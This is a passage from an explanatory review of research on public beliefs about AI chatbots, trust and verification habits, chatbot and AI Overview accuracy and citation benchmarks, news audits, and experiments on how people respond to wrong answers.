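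Cheng and colleagues also measured trust in AI. How often people used AI, their age, gender and ethnicity, and the month of the survey together accounted for 12% of the variation in trust. Adding all 20 metaphor families accounted for another 3%. People who compared AI to a library tended to trust it more, at least before the researchers adjusted for how warm and competent each metaphor sounded. But the small contribution from metaphors suggests that a person's picture of AI doesn't largely determine how much they trust it, unless a one-line metaphor is a very poor measure of that picture. The study also doesn't establish which came first, since people who already trust a system may choose a flattering comparison.

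### What the screen suggests

People also get their ideas about what a chatbot does from what they see on the page. For *How does AI chat change search behaviors?*, Capra and Arguello (2023) built a screen in March 2023 with Bing search results on the left and a chat window running a version of GPT-3.5 on the right. Ten students at a large US university used it to learn about osmosis, choose measures for comparing stocks and find out what causes income inequality. The system copied each search query to the chat but never sent the search results, so the model answered from what it had learned in training.

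Several students, when asked afterwards where the chat's answers came from, supposed that it was summarising the search results next to it. Capra and Arguello quote four who said something like this. One thought that some of the investment advice had obviously come from list articles in the results. Another compared the chat to the short answers that Google takes from a web page. Two other students had no idea where the answers came from.

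The guess was reasonable. Both halves of the screen responded to the same query, and they often agreed, as one would expect when a model has trained on a great deal of web text. But it would have misled anyone who relied on it. A student who thought the chat was a summary of the pages on the left would assume those pages supported it, when it might contain a claim that none of them made. On today's Google results page, where an AI Overview draws on retrieved pages, the same guess would be mostly right. (The findings are preliminary, since one researcher analysed the interviews in under a week.)

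Users of a chatbot that searches the web can have a fairly accurate picture of how it works. In *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI* (Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues, 2026), 20 students at a London university used Copilot in Microsoft's Edge browser to research the health effects of a cooking ingredient and to plan a day out. Most had used ChatGPT, but none had used Copilot before. They most commonly thought of it as a program that runs a web search on the prompt and summarises the results, which the researchers call "surprisingly close" to how it works. Copilot displayed messages such as "searching for vegetarian restaurants near Soho" before it answered, which were a strong hint.

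This better understanding gave the students only limited protection against false answers. They carried over habits from search engines, so they watched for sponsored links and suspected Copilot of favouring Microsoft's own pages. These concerns are sensible with a search engine, but they don't help anyone spot a sentence that the cited page doesn't support. Many students also believed that the same question would get the same answer later if the sources hadn't changed, but a language model can give a different answer even then.

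On matters of fact, the students trusted answers with citations whatever site the links led to, and they usually felt no need to open them. One said it wasn't worth the time if the answer already had the information needed. Another asked about the drawbacks of cooking with thyme and took a link to a health service site as a good sign. The site actually offered training in how to talk to people in distress, under a name that includes the word "thyme". The student noticed this only when the interviewer asked what the site was about, and then began to wonder about the answer, but still thought that bleeding or bruising sounded like a logical side effect.

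Seymour and colleagues had no comparison group that saw answers without links, so they can't measure how much trust the links added. That would take a design trial. The participants may also have been unusually ready to trust a citation because they were students, and the researchers point out that a reference in academic writing normally supports the sentence it follows.

### How many people look things up this way

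The London students did say they would check anything important, most of them with a search engine. *How Americans Use Search Engines to Get News* (Reed, 2026) reports that seven in ten US adults get news from search engines at least sometimes, often to learn more about a story or to find out whether it is true. But a search engine is no longer a fully independent check, because its results may include AI summaries. *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results* (Eddy, 2026) reports that 59% of US adults in August 2026 said they saw these summaries often or extremely often, up from 45% a year earlier, though some of that rise may come from people noticing them more. Someone who doubts a chatbot's answer and turns to Google may therefore be comparing it with another model's answer, possibly one based on the same pages.

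Looking things up is also the most common use of chatbots. In Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), a February survey of 5,119 US adults, 49% said they used chatbots and 42% said they used them to search for information, more than for any other purpose. About six in seven chatbot users therefore use them partly as a search tool. One adult in five had asked a chatbot for medical advice. In YouGov's *AI Usage* (2026), 60% of those who answered the question in April said they had used AI to look up an answer, compared with 40% who had used it to clarify a complex topic.

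These figures probably leave some people out. People don't always realise that AI is choosing or writing the information they see online, according to an article carried by MarketBeat about a 2025 poll. In Pew's February survey, 10% of adults weren't sure whether they had ever read an AI summary, which gives some idea of how many people that might be.

Chatbots are still a minor source of news and political information. Haner (2026) reports in *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots* that 15% of US adults got news from chatbots at least sometimes in August 2026, up from 9% in 2025, and that only 1% preferred to get it that way. Shortly before the midterm elections, Van Green (2026) reported in *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* that 8% were asking chatbots about the elections.

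What people use a chatbot for is weak evidence of how they think it works. The pollster chose the words "look up" in the YouGov survey, and people can ask a chatbot something they used to ask Google without having a theory of how either works. Pew's February survey asked people which technology first comes to mind when they think of AI (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026). About three in ten named chatbots, and only 3% or 4% named search engines. People may use chatbots and search engines for the same purpose and still regard them as different things.

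### Trust, noticed errors and checking

Surveys suggest that people's trust in chatbots is lukewarm, which is not what we would expect if they took chatbots for dependable reference works. In Pew Research Center's *Americans have mixed feelings about AI summaries in search results*, 53% of people who had seen such summaries by August 2025 had at least some trust in the information, but only 6% trusted it a lot, and 46% had little trust or none. In March 2026, Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* described trust in AI as still low even though more people were using it. Gottfried and colleagues found that a majority of Americans who don't use chatbots gave possible inaccuracy as one of their reasons.

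The people interviewed were also quite sceptical, although they often misunderstood how the systems worked. Most of Capra and Arguello's ten students did not fully trust the chat, and several complained that it gave no sources. Seymour and colleagues found that their participants were well aware of hallucinations.

Quite a few Americans seem to know that chatbots make things up without knowing that they work by predicting words. In the Searchlight survey, 51% correctly said that a hallucination is something the AI has made up, while 72% chose a wrong account of how a chatbot answers. At least 23% of the sample must therefore have got the first question right and the second wrong (51 + 72 − 100 = 23), though some of them will have guessed.

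Mishra reads the 51% more pessimistically, as a sign that half the public doesn't know AI can invent things. But the question partly tested whether people knew the word "hallucination". About 21% thought it meant the AI creates images in its mind, and 18% thought it meant the system was overwhelmed by too many questions. People can make either mistake and still know from experience that chatbots get things wrong. Mishra also suggests that people who think a chatbot looks up verified facts will trust it too much. That is plausible, but he doesn't report whether those who chose the database answer trusted AI more than other respondents did, which would have been a useful first check.

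Haner reports that 57% of people who ever get news from chatbots at least sometimes come across information they think is inaccurate. This is encouraging because these users are evidently reading with some care, but the figure doesn't measure how often chatbots are wrong. People report only the errors they notice, so a family historian who unknowingly copies an invented birth date into a family tree wouldn't report it. People may also count a true statement as false because it surprised them.

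The same problem affects a more positive result from Pew's February survey, in which 28% of adults said chatbots made them better informed and 5% said chatbots made them less informed. That 28% is more than half of chatbot users, and many of them are probably right. But anyone who had learned something false and believed it would also have said the chatbot made them better informed.

Figures on how often people check answers are scarcer and weaker. The marketing agency Clear Spark Digital (2026) surveyed 2,127 US adults in April and reported in a press release that only 17.4% of AI users always verify the information they get, and that 78.5% of Americans have acted on something an AI tool told them when making a decision in their own lives. The second figure is hard to reconcile with Pew's finding that about half of adults don't use chatbots, so the agency's sample probably contained too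 many keen users. "Always" is also a strict standard that few people would meet even when reading a newspaper.

In a 2025 health survey, only 12 of 63 chatbot users cross-checked the answers. With so few people, the true share could be anywhere from about 11% to 30%. The chatbot users also followed the advice less often than people who had used other sources, and someone who doesn't plan to act on an answer has less reason to check it. A low rate of checking is most worrying when people rely on the answers, so it needs to be read together with how often they followed the advice.

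General questions about trust are also limited because people don't trust a chatbot equally on every subject. Capra and Arguello's students were more comfortable with its answers when they matched what the students already knew. One student felt a need to check its advice about stocks but not its account of osmosis, which seemed to agree with what the student remembered. Capra and Arguello worry that this trust can spread. If a chatbot gives three causes of income inequality and the reader recognises two of them, the third may look more reliable than it is. Someone who tells Pew that they have "some" trust in AI summaries may mean that they would accept some answers at once and never act on others.

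People who say they distrust a chatbot may still rely on it when they are short of time. One of Capra and Arguello's students said they didn't trust the chat, having seen news stories that warned against it. As time ran out on the task about stocks, the same student pasted its answers straight into their notes.

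## Accuracy tests: how often the answers are wrong

Pasting a chatbot's answers straight into notes does little harm if the answers are nearly always right. How often they are right depends heavily on the question and on whether the chatbot searched the web. Published accuracy figures also depend on how testers score the answers.

Suppose a model is asked 100 questions. It answers 72 correctly and 18 wrongly, and declines the other 10. Its accuracy, the share of all questions it answers correctly, is 72%, and its abstention rate is 10%. Its error rate among the 90 answers it gave is 20%, which is the figure that matters to someone deciding whether to believe an answer they have received.

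Some testers also publish a "hallucination rate", but they define it in different ways. The testing company Artificial Analysis divides the number of wrong answers by the number of questions the model failed to answer correctly. For the model above, that is 18 out of 28, or 64%. This rate measures how often a model guesses when it doesn't know the answer. Anyone who mistook it for the share of answers that are false would overestimate that share by a factor of three.

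### Answers from memory

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues at Artificial Analysis, 2025) describes a test of what models know without looking anything up. The test has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. For one question, the model must give the heating value of coal coke, in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. The right answer is 24.8, and "25" counts as partly right. The prompt instructs the model to answer only if it is confident, and another model grades the answers. The main score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong.

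When the test came out in November 2025, a model that declined every question would have scored 0 and placed fourth out of 36 models. Claude 4.1 Opus had the best net score, 4.8. GPT-5 was right on 39% of the questions and, judging from its published hallucination rate, wrong on about 49%.

Models have improved a great deal since. On the original questions, Artificial Analysis recorded a top score of 33 in April 2026 and a score of 44 for GPT-6 Astra by about September. In October the company removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most scores. Even so, at the start of November its *AA-Omniscience v1.1* showed Gemini 4 Carbon in first place with 54. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%, but came third with a net score of 46. We can estimate from the published scores roughly how often each model was wrong.

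| | The model in the example | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 72% | 68% | about 59% |
| Wrong | 18% | about 22% | about 5% |
| Wrong, as a share of right and wrong answers | 20% | about 24% | about 7% |
| Hallucination rate as Artificial Analysis defines it | 64% | about 69% | 11% |
| Net score | 54 | 46 | 54 |

Gemini 4 Carbon has the same net score as the imaginary model but behaves quite differently. On these questions it gives about one false answer in 14, compared with one in four for Claude Fable 5.1, but it leaves more questions without a full answer. Someone who expects a chatbot to look things up would be much safer with Gemini 4 Carbon, because it is more likely to give no answer when it lacks the information.

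These percentages are a poor guide to how accurately chatbots answer everyday questions. Jackson and colleagues wanted questions that only an expert could answer, and they tried them on leading models to make sure the final set was hard enough. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) describes Google's test of answers from memory, which starts from questions that interest many users and can be answered from Wikipedia, but also keeps only those that are hard for models. A model that scores 68% on a set like this may correctly answer nearly everything an ordinary user asks in a day.

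Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleQA Verified*, also found flaws in SimpleQA, the question set that Kalai and colleagues used. It had incorrect entries in its answer key, near-duplicate questions and an uneven choice of topics, so they cut it down to 1,000 better questions. In September 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest score on the new set, 55.6 out of 100. The score combines accuracy over all the questions with accuracy over those the model attempted.

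Monperrus (2026), a software researcher in Stockholm, tested 29 models on his own biography, where he could spot any invention at once. A few of the leading models, including the GPT-5 family and Claude Sonnet 4.5, made nothing up. The test covered only one person, and a researcher with a public list of publications is far better documented than a provincial botanist. But the result suggests that the three false birthdays from DeepSeek-V3 are a poor guide to what the best models do now.

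Developers also publish their own figures, which can be hard to interpret. Fortune (2026) compared archived copies of OpenAI's launch page for GPT-6 Astra and found that the model's stated hallucination rate changed from 4.2% to 2% within hours, while the rate for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, changed from 12.2% to 9.4%. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers reflected its best estimates. The new model had a much lower rate than the old one in both versions of the page. But both rates changed by more than two points, so a two-point difference between rival products is weak evidence that one is more accurate.

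### How much searching helps

The closest thing to a comparison of answers with and without search also uses SimpleQA. At the request of *The New York Times*, the AI startup Oumi entered all 4,326 questions into Google and graded the AI Overviews. The Star's *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?* (2026), a reprint of the Times article, reports that 85% were correct in October 2025 and 91% in February 2026, after Google switched the feature from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3.

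When Kalai and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro answer the same questions from memory, it got only 71% right. In Google's own testing, Gemini 3 without search was wrong 28% of the time. Searching therefore seems to remove about two-thirds of the errors on such questions. The estimate is rough because the graders differed and AI Overviews run on a customised version of Gemini.

Google objected that SimpleQA contains mistakes and that its questions are unlike what people search for. The first objection is correct, as Google's own researchers had shown, and the faulty answer key probably makes AI Overviews look less accurate than they are. The second is a good reason to distrust the article's claim that Google gives tens of millions of wrong answers an hour. That figure comes from applying a 9% error rate to more than five trillion searches a year, which gives about 51 million errors an hour. The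 calculation treats every search as if it produced an AI Overview and were as hard as a SimpleQA question.

The first assumption is certainly false. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, ran 55,393 trending searches between March and April 2026 and got an AI Overview for 13.7% of them. Applying that rate alone would reduce the 51 million to about 7 million. This is still a rough guess, since trending searches aren't typical either, and overviews appeared for 64.7% of searches phrased as questions.

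Two of Oumi's examples show how an answer can go wrong after a search. Google gave 1987 as the year Bob Marley's home became a museum, but the museum opened in May 1986. Of the three pages it linked to, one had no date, one was vague and the third, on Wikipedia, gave both years. In the other example, Google found the right website, that of the Classical Music Hall of Fame, which lists the cellist Yo-Yo Ma among its members, but the AI Overview stated that there was no record of his induction.

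Web search can also make chatbots more likely to answer questions they used to decline. NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, regularly tests chatbots on false claims in the news. In its August 2024 audit, chatbots repeated the false claims 18% of the time and declined to answer 31% of the time. A year later, with web search, they repeated false claims 35% of the time and never declined to answer, according to beSpacific's *Chatbots Spread Falsehoods 35% of the Time*.

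The doubling is less alarming than it looks, because the chatbots also gave more good answers. The share of responses that were neither falsehoods nor refusals rose from 51% to 65%. Among the answers they gave, the share that repeated a falsehood rose from 26% to 35%. That is still a deterioration, and Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) reports NewsGuard's view that the chatbots had become more prone to spreading falsehoods during breaking news, when people are most likely to consult them.

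### Links that don't support the answer

A chatbot can make a false statement, cite a real page that doesn't support what it wrote, or cite a page or book that doesn't exist. These failures are worth counting separately, because a statement may well be true even when its citation doesn't support it, and a chatbot may say something false by accurately repeating a source that is wrong.

Oumi found that AI Overviews became harder to check as they became more accurate. In October 2025, 37% of the correct answers linked to pages that didn't fully support them, rising to 56% by February 2026. Combining these figures with the accuracy scores shows that the share of all answers that were both correct and fully supported by their links fell from about 54% to 40%.

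Xu and colleagues report a much lower figure, with 11.0% of claims lacking support. They used a language model to split 7,491 AI Overviews into 98,020 claims and compare each claim with the full text of the cited pages. For 7.0% of claims, no cited page mentioned the matter. For example, one overview stated that tickets for the Coachella festival were available on a site that none of its sources named. For another 2.7%, a cited page contradicted the claim. One overview described the Artemis II spacecraft as orbiting the Moon, but its source explained that the craft would loop around the Moon without entering orbit. For the remaining 1.4%, the cited pages disagreed with each other.

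The two results are closer than they look, because Oumi counted whole answers and Xu and colleagues counted claims. An AI Overview makes about 13 claims on average, so even a low rate of unsupported claims can affect many overviews. Only 41.9% of the overviews that Xu and colleagues checked had support for every claim. The other 58% had at least one unsupported claim, which is close to Oumi's 56%. For a reader deciding whether to trust one sentence, the relevant figure is the 11% of claims that lacked support, while the 58% is more relevant to copying a whole overview.

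Even the 11% may be too high. Xu and colleagues didn't read cited pages on social media and video sites, and if those pages supported every doubtful claim they might have supported, the figure would fall to about 5.3%. Weather forecasts were also hard to check because the cited page had often changed by the time the researchers downloaded it. The checking seems sound, since two people who reviewed 100 of the model's verdicts agreed with 98. Health had the highest share of supported claims, at 94.8%. The researchers also found little connection between a cited site's credibility and how faithfully the overview reported it, so a link to a respected newspaper is weak evidence that the newspaper printed what the overview attributes to it.

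Early AI search tools were particularly bad at tracing quotations. In March 2025 the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University published a test of eight such tools. It gave them passages from 200 news articles and asked for each article's headline, publisher, date and web address. Fortune (2025) reports that the tools were wrong more than 60% of the time and that their answers rarely expressed any doubt. Error rates ranged from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3. Many of the links didn't work, including 154 of the 200 that Grok 3 supplied. The write-up, Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, is still widely quoted, but the products it tested are now well over a year and a half old.

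Chatbots also make mistakes when they cite academic papers. In a 2025 study in *JMIR Mental Health*, Jake Linardon and colleagues had GPT-4o write six literature reviews and then tried to find the 176 works it cited. Of these, 35 (20%) didn't exist. Another 64 were real, but the reference contained an error, most often in the code that identifies the paper online. The headline of Mallett's *Study: ChatGPT Fabricates References More Than Half the Time* (2025) is accurate only if both groups count as fabrications.

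GPT-4o made up 6% of its references on major depression, which has an enormous literature, but 28% on binge eating disorder and 29% on body dysmorphic disorder, which researchers have studied much less. We would expect this pattern from the theory of one-off facts. It is also the worst pattern for readers, because they most need references on subjects they don't know well.

### News and public information

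Broadcasters and fact-checkers run most of the large audits, so the audits tend to be about news. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, worked with the BBC and 21 other media organisations in 18 countries. Their journalists graded answers in 14 languages from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They graded more than 3,000 answers, according to Security Management's *With AI News Summaries, Verify Then Trust*.

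The best-known result is that 45% of the answers had at least one significant problem, but not all of these problems were factual errors. AIB's *AI assistants misrepresent news content, says major study* breaks the figure into overlapping parts: 31% of answers had serious sourcing problems, including missing attributions, and 20% had major accuracy problems, including outdated information. The 20% figure is the one to compare with the other tests here. Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers, more than double the rate of any other assistant, which the EBU (2025) attributes largely to its poor sourcing.

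The journalists were judging how well AI products handled journalism, often their own organisation's, so they may have been strict. They were also well placed to notice when an answer distorted a story.

The study partly repeated one that the BBC had carried out on its own content and published in February 2025. The EBU and BBC warn against comparing the international figures with that earlier study, but the BBC's results from the two studies can be compared, and the share of answers with significant problems fell from 51% to 37%. In the earlier study, 13% of the quotations that the assistants attributed to BBC articles either differed from the original or weren't in the article. Exact quotation is difficult for a system that writes one token at a time, because a slightly reworded sentence may be almost as probable as the original wording.

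In a newer audit on a similar scale, Forum AI asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions about the news and published the results in May 2026. Nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained at least one factual error, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). Long answers have more chances to include an error, so the chatbots may have got the main point wrong less often than that. The article also gives a figure of 90%, which counts bias and poor choice of sources as well as errors.

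Even chatbots that search the web can get very recent events wrong. Late in 2025 a data analyst in Toronto asked Google when the wrestler Hulk Hogan had died, and the AI Overview replied that there were no credible reports of his death, directly above a newspaper headline about it. Errors about facts that change with little publicity can be worse, because nothing on the page alerts the reader to them. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked several leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* describes many of the answers as reliable, and none repeated the central falsehoods about sensitive topics such as asylum support. But some gave old figures or policies as current, and several described rules from one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied across the whole country.

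All mistakes count equally in an error rate. Getting the year wrong for Bob Marley's museum counts as much as giving the wrong country's rules on a benefit, though only the second could cost somebody money. A chatbot with a 5% error rate could do more harm than one with a 15% rate if its errors were about medicines and the other's were about pop music. Harm also depends on whether anyone believes the error and acts on it, which a test of answers alone can't measure.

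### Compared with encyclopedias and ordinary search

People who use a chatbot are usually using it in place of another imperfect source. In a well-known 2005 test, the journal *Nature* sent experts pairs of science articles from Wikipedia and *Encyclopaedia Britannica* without telling them which was which. In 42 pairs, the experts found 162 errors, omissions or misleading statements in Wikipedia and 123 in Britannica, or about four per Wikipedia article and three per Britannica article. They found four serious errors in each encyclopedia. Britannica disputed the study in 2006, and *Nature* stood by it.

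Errors per article can't be converted into errors per question, because an encyclopedia article makes far more statements than a chatbot's reply. Four errors in an article could mean that nearly every sentence is right. For a very rough comparison, the figures from Xu and colleagues work out to about one claim contradicted by its cited source for every three AI Overviews. An overview may therefore have fewer errors than a 2005 Wikipedia article simply because it is shorter. The two studies also used different standards, since *Nature*'s experts relied on their own knowledge of the subject and Xu and colleagues checked only the cited pages. The 2005 result is useful mainly as a reminder that respected reference works contain mistakes too.

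Ordinary search is the more important comparison, and most audits leave it out. The Decoder criticizes the Oumi test for this, noting that websites also contain errors and that people might have been no better informed without the AI Overviews. The Tow Center made a partial comparison, because it chose only passages for which an ordinary Google search returned the original article in the first three results. This shows that the AI tools failed at something a search engine does easily, but it can't show which is better in general, because Google was certain to succeed on every passage.

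Xu and colleagues used credibility ratings to compare the sites that AI Overviews cite with the ordinary results on the same page. The cited sites were clearly more credible than the first page as a whole, where about half the links went to social media and similar platforms. They were slightly less credible than the top three results, where many people stop reading. So a careful searcher loses little or nothing in source quality by ignoring the overview.

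*We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), by the American public radio network NPR, describes the most direct comparison of chatbot and search engine answers, an experiment from July 2026. NPR and NewsGuard took 15 false stories spread by Russia, China or Iran and wrote two questions about each, one neutral and one that assumed the story was true, such as why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. They put the 30 questions to six chatbots with web access and four search engines.

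The chatbots debunked the false story about three-quarters of the time on average. To compare them with search engines, NPR counted how often each failed to challenge the story at all, and the chatbots failed less often. Their lead is more convincing because the standard for search engines was lenient. A results page passed if at least one relevant link didn't repeat the falsehood, whether or not a real person would have clicked on it.

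AI summaries did worse than the ordinary links around them. Google's summaries debunked most of the stories, Bing's failed on most, and DuckDuckGo's fell in between. Bing showed a summary for fewer than half of the 30 questions, so its poor result is based on fewer than 15 answers. Google objected that such searches are rare and that some answers marked as failures contained useful context. NPR's examples partly support the second point. Meta AI repeated a false report about Ukrainian soldiers staying illegally in France and attributed it to a magazine that had never published it, but added in its sixth paragraph that it could find no official confirmation.

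Two other checks from the same summer are less favourable. Full Fact (2026) found that several models repeated false claims circulating online, even after it had published corrections. Australian research found that Google's AI overviews reinforce some conspiracy theories (Kasianenko, Nagappa and Gardam, 2026). Neither contradicts NPR's result, because a chatbot can repeat many falsehoods and still do better than a page of links.

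NPR's result may not apply to much beyond this kind of propaganda. NewsGuard had fact-checked all 15 stories, and a well-known false story usually attracts other fact checks too. Morgan Wack, a University of Zurich researcher whom NPR interviewed, has found that AI tools give inaccurate information more often when poor sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce. Anyone searching for the botanist has this problem, because her birth date appears on a genealogy site and perhaps nowhere else.

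## Controlled experiments: what people do with a wrong answer

Researchers test whether people believe a chatbot's false answers by giving groups the same factual task with different tools, usually assigned at random, and comparing the groups' conclusions.

Researchers studying how people react to chatbot errors usually arrange for the errors to occur. They choose a question that the model tends to get wrong, or decide in advance which participants will see a false answer. The share of people misled in such an experiment therefore measures how people respond to a wrong answer, not how often chatbots give one.

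### Choosing a car

In the spring of 2023, researchers at Microsoft asked 90 Americans to imagine running a delivery service and choosing between two sport utility vehicles (SUVs) (Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues, 2025, *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*). The better vehicle was the one with more cargo space for its length. Each person made five such choices. Some used a search engine that returned links from Bing, and the others used an "AI-generated search tool" that ran on GPT-3.5 and answered without searching the web.

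On the first four choices, the AI group chose correctly 95% of the time and the search group 92%, a difference that could easily be chance. But the AI group was faster, taking 1.6 minutes per choice against 3.4. They also typed fewer queries (1.9 against 2.5), because they tended to ask for the whole comparison at once, while searchers looked up one vehicle or one measurement at a time.

The fifth choice was the same for everyone and included the 2020 Toyota 4Runner. The researchers picked this car because GPT-3.5 tended to give its cargo space with the rear seats up, but the task called for the space with the seats folded down. The mistake made the roomier vehicle look like the smaller one. In the search group 93% chose correctly, compared with 47% in the AI group.

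The number of queries that the 51 people in the AI group typed on this last choice helps to explain the result.

| Queries on the fifth choice | People | Chose correctly | Chose wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 30 | 7 | 23 |
| Two | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| Four or more | 11 | 11 | 0 |

The 11 people in this table who typed four or more queries never saw the false figure, because the model answered all of their queries correctly. Their results therefore don't show that double-checking caught the error. Everyone who did see the false figure chose the wrong car, and none of them asked about that measurement again. Among the people who asked only once, most who got a false answer had pasted in the wording of the task, while those who got a true answer had tended to rephrase it. So whether someone was misled depended largely on how they happened to word the question.

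*Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (2023), an earlier version of the paper, points out that the false figure was abnormally small for such a large vehicle, so participants also had a clue that it was wrong. Afterwards, the AI group rated their tool no less reliable than the search group rated theirs and enjoyed using it much more (4.4 out of 5 against 3.1).

The participants had little reason to be careful, because they earned a flat four dollars however well they chose. Somebody spending their own money on a car would probably check more carefully. Accepting the first answer may even have been sensible. If one choice in twenty were as hard for the model as the fifth, the AI group would finish at most two or three percentage points behind the search group, in half the time. Accepting the first answer is much worse for someone who asks mainly about things the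 model gets wrong, and that person has no way of knowing this.

People who save time by using a chatbot may learn less, even when its answer is right. Shah and Bender argued that people learn from the work of searching, and *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search* (2025) provides some support for this. In seven experiments with 10,462 participants, people who learned about a topic from a model's synthesis tended to gain shallower knowledge than people who used web search. The theory behind the experiments predicts this even when both groups see the same core facts, because a summary leaves the reader less to find and put together. Shallow knowledge can still be accurate, but it may leave people less able to recognize when a later answer is wrong.

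### Colouring the doubtful numbers

Spatharioti and colleagues then tested whether highlighting uncertain answers would make people check them. They gave 120 new participants a tool built on GPT-3, an older model that gave the researchers access to the probability of each token. For a measurement such as "47.2", the software looked up the probability that the model had given to "47". One group saw the number in red if this probability was 50% or less and in green if it was higher. A second group saw only the red highlighting, and a third saw plain text.

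This experiment had three choices, and the last was again the hard one. On that choice, 26% of people who saw plain text got it right, compared with 58% of those who saw red and green numbers and 53% of those who saw only red ones. Most of the gain came from people who saw a red number and asked again. Among people in the coloured groups whose first query asked for the full comparison, 5 of 24 asked again on the second choice, when the answer was right, and 15 of 31 did on the third. In the plain-text group, 2 of 19 asked again on each of these choices, although all 19 had a right answer on the second and a wrong one on the third.

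The experiment's design made the colours look somewhat more effective than they might be in ordinary use. The researchers gave the model the correct measurements for every query except the first one on the last choice, so anyone who asked a second time got the correct answer. An ordinary chatbot might repeat its mistake. Even with this help, about half of the people who had asked for the full comparison and could see a red number didn't follow it up.

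Still, the trial shows that many people who accept a false answer would have checked it if something on the screen had given them a reason to, even without being told how a language model works.

### ChatGPT against Google

Jacob, Kerrigan and Bastos (2025), in *The Chat-Chamber Effect*, tested a harder subject by asking 50 people in India and 64 postgraduate students in Ireland which openly LGBTQIA+ politicians had won office in their country, and when. Some used Google, and the others used ChatGPT 3.5, which made errors of its own. It couldn't search the web, but the correct answers all dated from before its training data ended in 2021.

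| Correct answers about openly LGBTQIA+ office-holders | ChatGPT 3.5 | Google |
|---|---|---|
| India: state legislators | 3 of 25 | 24 of 25 |
| India: members of parliament | 12 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| India: village councils | 0 of 25 | 21 of 25 |
| Ireland: county councillors | 0 of 34 | 16 of 30 |
| Ireland: members of parliament | 1 of 34 | 18 of 30 |
| Ireland: members of the European Parliament | 1 of 34 | 9 of 30 |
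| Ireland: prime ministers and their deputies | 8 of 34 | 18 of 30 |

The gap is very large, but these scores measure the tools more than the people. Participants could word their questions as they liked, but Jacob and colleagues told them not to switch tools or change an answer once they had it, so anyone who distrusted ChatGPT's reply still had to submit it.

ChatGPT's one respectable score may be partly luck. Sixteen of its 22 wrong answers about Indian state legislators denied that any had ever won a seat, and the same denial happened to be correct for the Indian parliament. The other six wrong answers contained invented names. In Ireland, ChatGPT often named nobody and suggested that the student consult official websites or community organisations. Jacob and colleagues counted this as a failure. It does fail as a search result, but it can't mislead anyone and is close to what we would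 want from a model that lacks the correct information.

The evidence about trust comes from interviews held the following week with 23 of the participants. Only 2 of the 11 ChatGPT users had verified what they were told, compared with 10 of the 12 Google users. These figures are not fully comparable, because Google users had to compare several sites to get an answer at all, and some of them described this when asked about verification. ChatGPT users already had an answer, so checking it was extra work, which one said would have been "slightly arduous".

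Several of the ChatGPT users had come to believe something false about a real person. The chatbot had labelled some heterosexual politicians as gay, and interviewees found reasons to believe it, such as a politician's marital troubles or support for gay rights. A false answer can be very persuasive when it fits what someone already half believes. However, the interviewees were volunteers, nearly all in their twenties, and the model they used was weak on this subject.

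### When people have both tools

Outside experiments, people don't have to choose between a chatbot and a search engine, and most chatbots can now search. Comparisons that allow for this have been more favorable to chatbots. *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) describes two from 2025. Liang and colleagues had people complete 24 tasks with both Bing Chat and ordinary Bing. Participants did equally well with each but felt more successful with Bing Chat. Kaiser and colleagues compared ChatGPT with Google and let both groups visit other websites. The ChatGPT users visited fewer websites and made equally good choices.

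Average scores like these can hide what happens when the chatbot is wrong, so Yazan and colleagues controlled how often it was wrong. They gave 199 people six difficult multiple-choice questions, each with a chatbot's answer already on the screen. The chatbot ran on GPT-4.1, could search the web and supplied working links. The researchers sampled its answers until they had a right one and a wrong one for every question, then showed each participant three of each. The model produced the errors, but the researchers lightly edited them and deliberately showed them to participants. One question asked which single man-eating animal had killed the most people. The right answer was the Champawat tigress, and the chatbot's wrong answer was a mosquito.

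A button beside the chatbot opened a page of Google results without an AI summary. Participants could also use any other site or chatbot, and a browser extension recorded which pages they opened.

Checking was mostly a matter of habit. Of the 199 people, 82 opened ordinary web pages for every question and 63 never opened any. People who trusted chatbots more were less likely to look elsewhere. Whether the answer on the screen was right or wrong made no detectable difference to whether people opened another source.

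Opening more web pages was not associated with better answers either, partly because the researchers chose questions on which sources conflict. One asked which South American country comes second to Brazil in plant biodiversity. The answer was Colombia, but both the chatbot's wrong answer and a Wikipedia page on the subject ranked Venezuela higher, so a reader who checked could have found the error confirmed. Yazan and colleagues also suspect that people anchored on the chatbot's answer and stopped at the first page that agreed with it. They cite Aslett and colleagues (2024), who found in five experiments that searching online about false news stories made people more likely to believe them.

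Yazan and colleagues found that people who generally used other AI tools were more accurate, but a given person was no more accurate on the questions where they used them more. This suggests that people who consult a second chatbot are better at such questions, not that the second chatbot helps. The results therefore give little support to the researchers' suggestion of using other AI tools to check answers.

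The sample was also unusual because most people dropped out when they learned they had to install the extension. Those who stayed may have been more comfortable with technology than the general public, or less worried about privacy.

### How well readers can tell right from wrong

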